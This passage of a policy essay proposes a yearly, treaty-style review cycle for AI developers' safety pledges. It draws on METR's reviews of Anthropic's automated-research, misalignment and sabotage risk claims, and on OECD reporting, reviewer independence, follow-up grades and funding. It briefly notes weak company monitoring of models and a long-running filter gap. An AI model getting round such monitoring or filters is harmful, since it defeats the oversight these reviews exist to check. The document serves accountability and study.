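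From August to October, METR saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. It also redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

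That table is a good model for an auditor because it shows readers which parts they have to take on trust, although it doesn't let them check the verdict.

In an earlier review, in May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR's close reading found that the company's summary had counted one missing response as a negative answer, which mattered because the sample was small. METR also objected to how the survey was framed and said the company had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

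| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR on the conclusion | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | Risk is very low | Agreed | Inadequate; METR relied on later evidence |
| October 2026, misalignment | Risk is low | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently |
| November 2026, automated research | Risk is low | Agreed | An early warning threshold may already have been crossed |

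A yes-or-no indicator such as "An outside reviewer agreed with the developer's risk rating" would show three successes here. An auditor should record separately whether the conclusion seems right and whether the developer's evidence supports it. The second question is closer to the pledge, because a developer that gets the rating right by chance hasn't kept a promise to assess its risks.

Reviewers also need to track changes to the threshold itself. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to Anthropic's safety policy. The change may have been a sensible clarification, but it appeared in the same report that left METR unsure whether the company had crossed the threshold. A version history would show the old and new wording side by side.

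### How independent the reviewers are

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

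Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

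The criticism of METR's authority is fair, but its published findings don't read like those of a captured reviewer. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that the company's monitoring looked weak and that the company might have crossed a threshold. The weakness is mostly in the arrangement, because a reviewer could be less candid under the same terms without readers noticing.

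Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worrying that talk of auditing is premature because companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but several are judgements such as "somewhat unlikely", which no single record could disprove. The objection is weaker for pledges about conduct, because an auditor doesn't need a mature science of misalignment to find out whether a developer tested a model before launch or answered an employee's concern on time. But Cotra is right that the evidence often can't support a firm verdict on pledges to keep risk below a threshold.

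### Reporting under the Hiroshima process

The closest AI equivalent of a regular state report comes from the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large democracies. In 2023, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's 11 actions include testing for risks, reporting on capabilities and investing in security.

The OECD launched a common questionnaire for the code in February 2025 and published the first 20 responses that April. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, along with several Japanese companies. The questions cover seven subjects, including identifying risks, handling incidents and marking AI-generated content. Because every organisation answers the same questions, readers can compare their answers more easily than they could compare separate blog posts.

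However, the OECD does not verify the answers or grade the companies. Each organisation decides how much detail to give, and most answers describe policies and procedures in prose. The answers resemble a state's report to a treaty body, but the process lacks the questions, hearing, findings and follow-up that make a state report useful. No panel asks a company why its answer omits a model, or whether it fixed the problem it described the previous year.

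The questionnaire would still be a sensible place to start because many developers already know how to complete it. To give outsiders figures to challenge, the OECD could add a short table to the existing prose with counts of covered releases, releases tested in time, incidents found and incidents reported.

### A yearly cycle for developers

An auditor could combine the UN's sequence with the access METR has obtained. The dates below are for a review of the previous calendar year.

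| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Developer's report | The developer files its indicators, its register of releases and incidents, and any changes to its commitments |
| 31 March | Outside submissions | Employees, testers, researchers and affected groups comment on the public part of the report |
| 15 April | Questions | The reviewers publish a list of issues and request records |
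| 15 May | Answers | The developer replies in writing |
| Early June | Hearing | The reviewers question senior staff in public, then discuss sensitive records in private |
| 30 June | Findings | The reviewers publish a profile for each pledge, with their reasons and recommendations |
| 31 December | Follow-up | The developer reports on up to three urgent recommendations, and the reviewers grade its progress |

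The findings come out about four months after the report. A faster full review is probably unrealistic, since METR's November review came out 113 days after the date of the models it assessed. But four months is a long time in AI development, and an event from the previous January would be almost 18 months old by the end of June. The reviewers should also open a short special review whenever a developer crosses a threshold, weakens a commitment or has a serious incident.

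Fixed dates matter most when a company would rather not report. If the company submits nothing by 1 March, the review should go ahead on the same timetable, using public evidence and outside submissions. Suppose that, in the hypothetical audit with twelve indicators, the reviewers could confirm only the four published policies. The other eight results would be undisclosed, so the total could be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 per cent. If the developer gave no good reason for withholding them, the reviewers could treat all eight as failed. A company with some good results would then usually do better by reporting.

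People who send information to the reviewers need protection. Treaty bodies adopted the San José Guidelines in 2015 to deal with reprisals against people who cooperate with them. Developers should similarly promise not to punish staff or contractors who write to the reviewers, and should waive any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from writing. The reviewers should put each serious allegation to the company before they rely on it, without revealing who made it.

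The developer should be able to correct factual errors before publication and ask the reviewers to leave out details that would help a thief or a terrorist, but it should not be able to veto their conclusions. If the parties disagree about a redaction, someone both accepted in advance could decide. The published text should list every important item withheld, as METR did in November. The reviewers should also be able to reopen old findings. In August 2026, Anthropic retroactively worsened one of its risk ratings after discovering a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months.

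When a company revises its own report during a review, readers need to see both versions. In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and described the differences between the reviews in an appendix. Without the earlier review, a reader might have thought Anthropic got everything right the first time.

### Grading what happened next

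The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the UN's treaty on civil and political rights, grades states' follow-up to its recommendations on a scale from A to E that would also suit reviews of AI developers.

| Grade | Meaning for a state | Example for a developer told to test every update |
|---|---|---|
| A | Largely satisfactory action | It changed the rule, and a sample of updates confirms that it follows it |
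| B | Partly satisfactory action | It changed the rule but missed some updates |
| C | Unsatisfactory action | It replied that it is studying the matter |
| D | No cooperation | It did not reply |
| E | Action contrary to the recommendation | It exempted more updates from testing |

Unlike Alston's categories for replies, these grades assess what a party did, so a developer that fully and honestly explained why it had done nothing would still get a C.

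The last grade, E, is particularly useful for AI pledges because developers can rewrite them. If a company responds to criticism of a rule by deleting it, the company is technically no longer in breach, but reviewers can give it an E so that the deletion doesn't look like progress.

Grading at six months will sometimes be too early, since a new security system may take a year to install. In those cases, the reviewers can set and grade an interim step, such as a signed contract or a completed design. A public tracker like the British one would show which recommendations are still open and for how long.

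### Who could run and pay for it

METR has the most relevant experience. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk claims repeatedly, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It has also shown that one team can examine several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their operations. But a single nonprofit with close links to the field can't easily review a dozen developers every year, and it would be unhealthy for the public to depend on one group's judgement.

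A government body such as AISI has more standing and can handle classified material. But it depends on companies' goodwill, as Anthropic showed when it released a model without submitting it to AISI, and ministers may want to attract the same companies to their country. An industry association would have the expertise but little credibility.

The best arrangement is probably a small panel that decides the findings and several technical teams that do the fieldwork. Governments, researchers and civil society groups could each appoint some of the panel's members for fixed terms. METR, AISI and specialist audit firms could examine the records, and the team assigned to each developer could change every few years. As with Colombia, the party under review would have no say in who judges it.

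Brundage and colleagues estimate that a review deep enough to check process indicators costs at least about $1 million. Reviewing the twelve developers that had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025 would therefore cost at least about $12 million each year. An equal share would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law, and a far smaller percentage for the largest developers. A levy proportional to revenue would be fairer to small companies.

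The companies should pay into a common fund several years in advance, so that none of them pays its own reviewer or can shorten a review by paying late. The UN committee's common budget gives it the same independence, but late or unpaid contributions can still shorten its reviews. Foundations and governments could contribute too, though an annual grant that a new minister can cancel would make the funding unreliable again.

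### A company's power to withdraw

States can't easily escape their duty to report, because the Covenant has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried to leave the companion treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the Human Rights Committee held that a state could not withdraw from it. A government can file late, send no delegation or ignore the findings, and many do at least one of these. But the obligation remains, and reviewers will mention the lapse at the next review.

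A developer can leave a review much more easily than a state can leave a treaty. It can refuse to provide a record, end an evaluator's access or delete the pledge under review. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has also compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges points out that the comparison fails on authority, because a bank cannot send its supervisor away.

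A contract could make up for part of what is missing without a treaty. The developer could grant access for three years, agree to give 12 months' notice before ending it, and let the reviewers finish any review already under way. It could also agree that any promise in force on 1 January remains subject to review for the whole year, even if the company deletes it in February. The reviewers should have the right to announce any refusal or early termination at once. A company could still break the contract and pay damages, so only a legal duty, such as the independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028, would come close to binding a developer the way a treaty binds a state.

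If a developer leaves, the panel should continue to review it from public evidence and outside submissions, as the UN committee does with states that fail to report. The company would remain in the published findings each year, with most of its process and outcome indicators marked "undisclosed" next to the date it withdrew.
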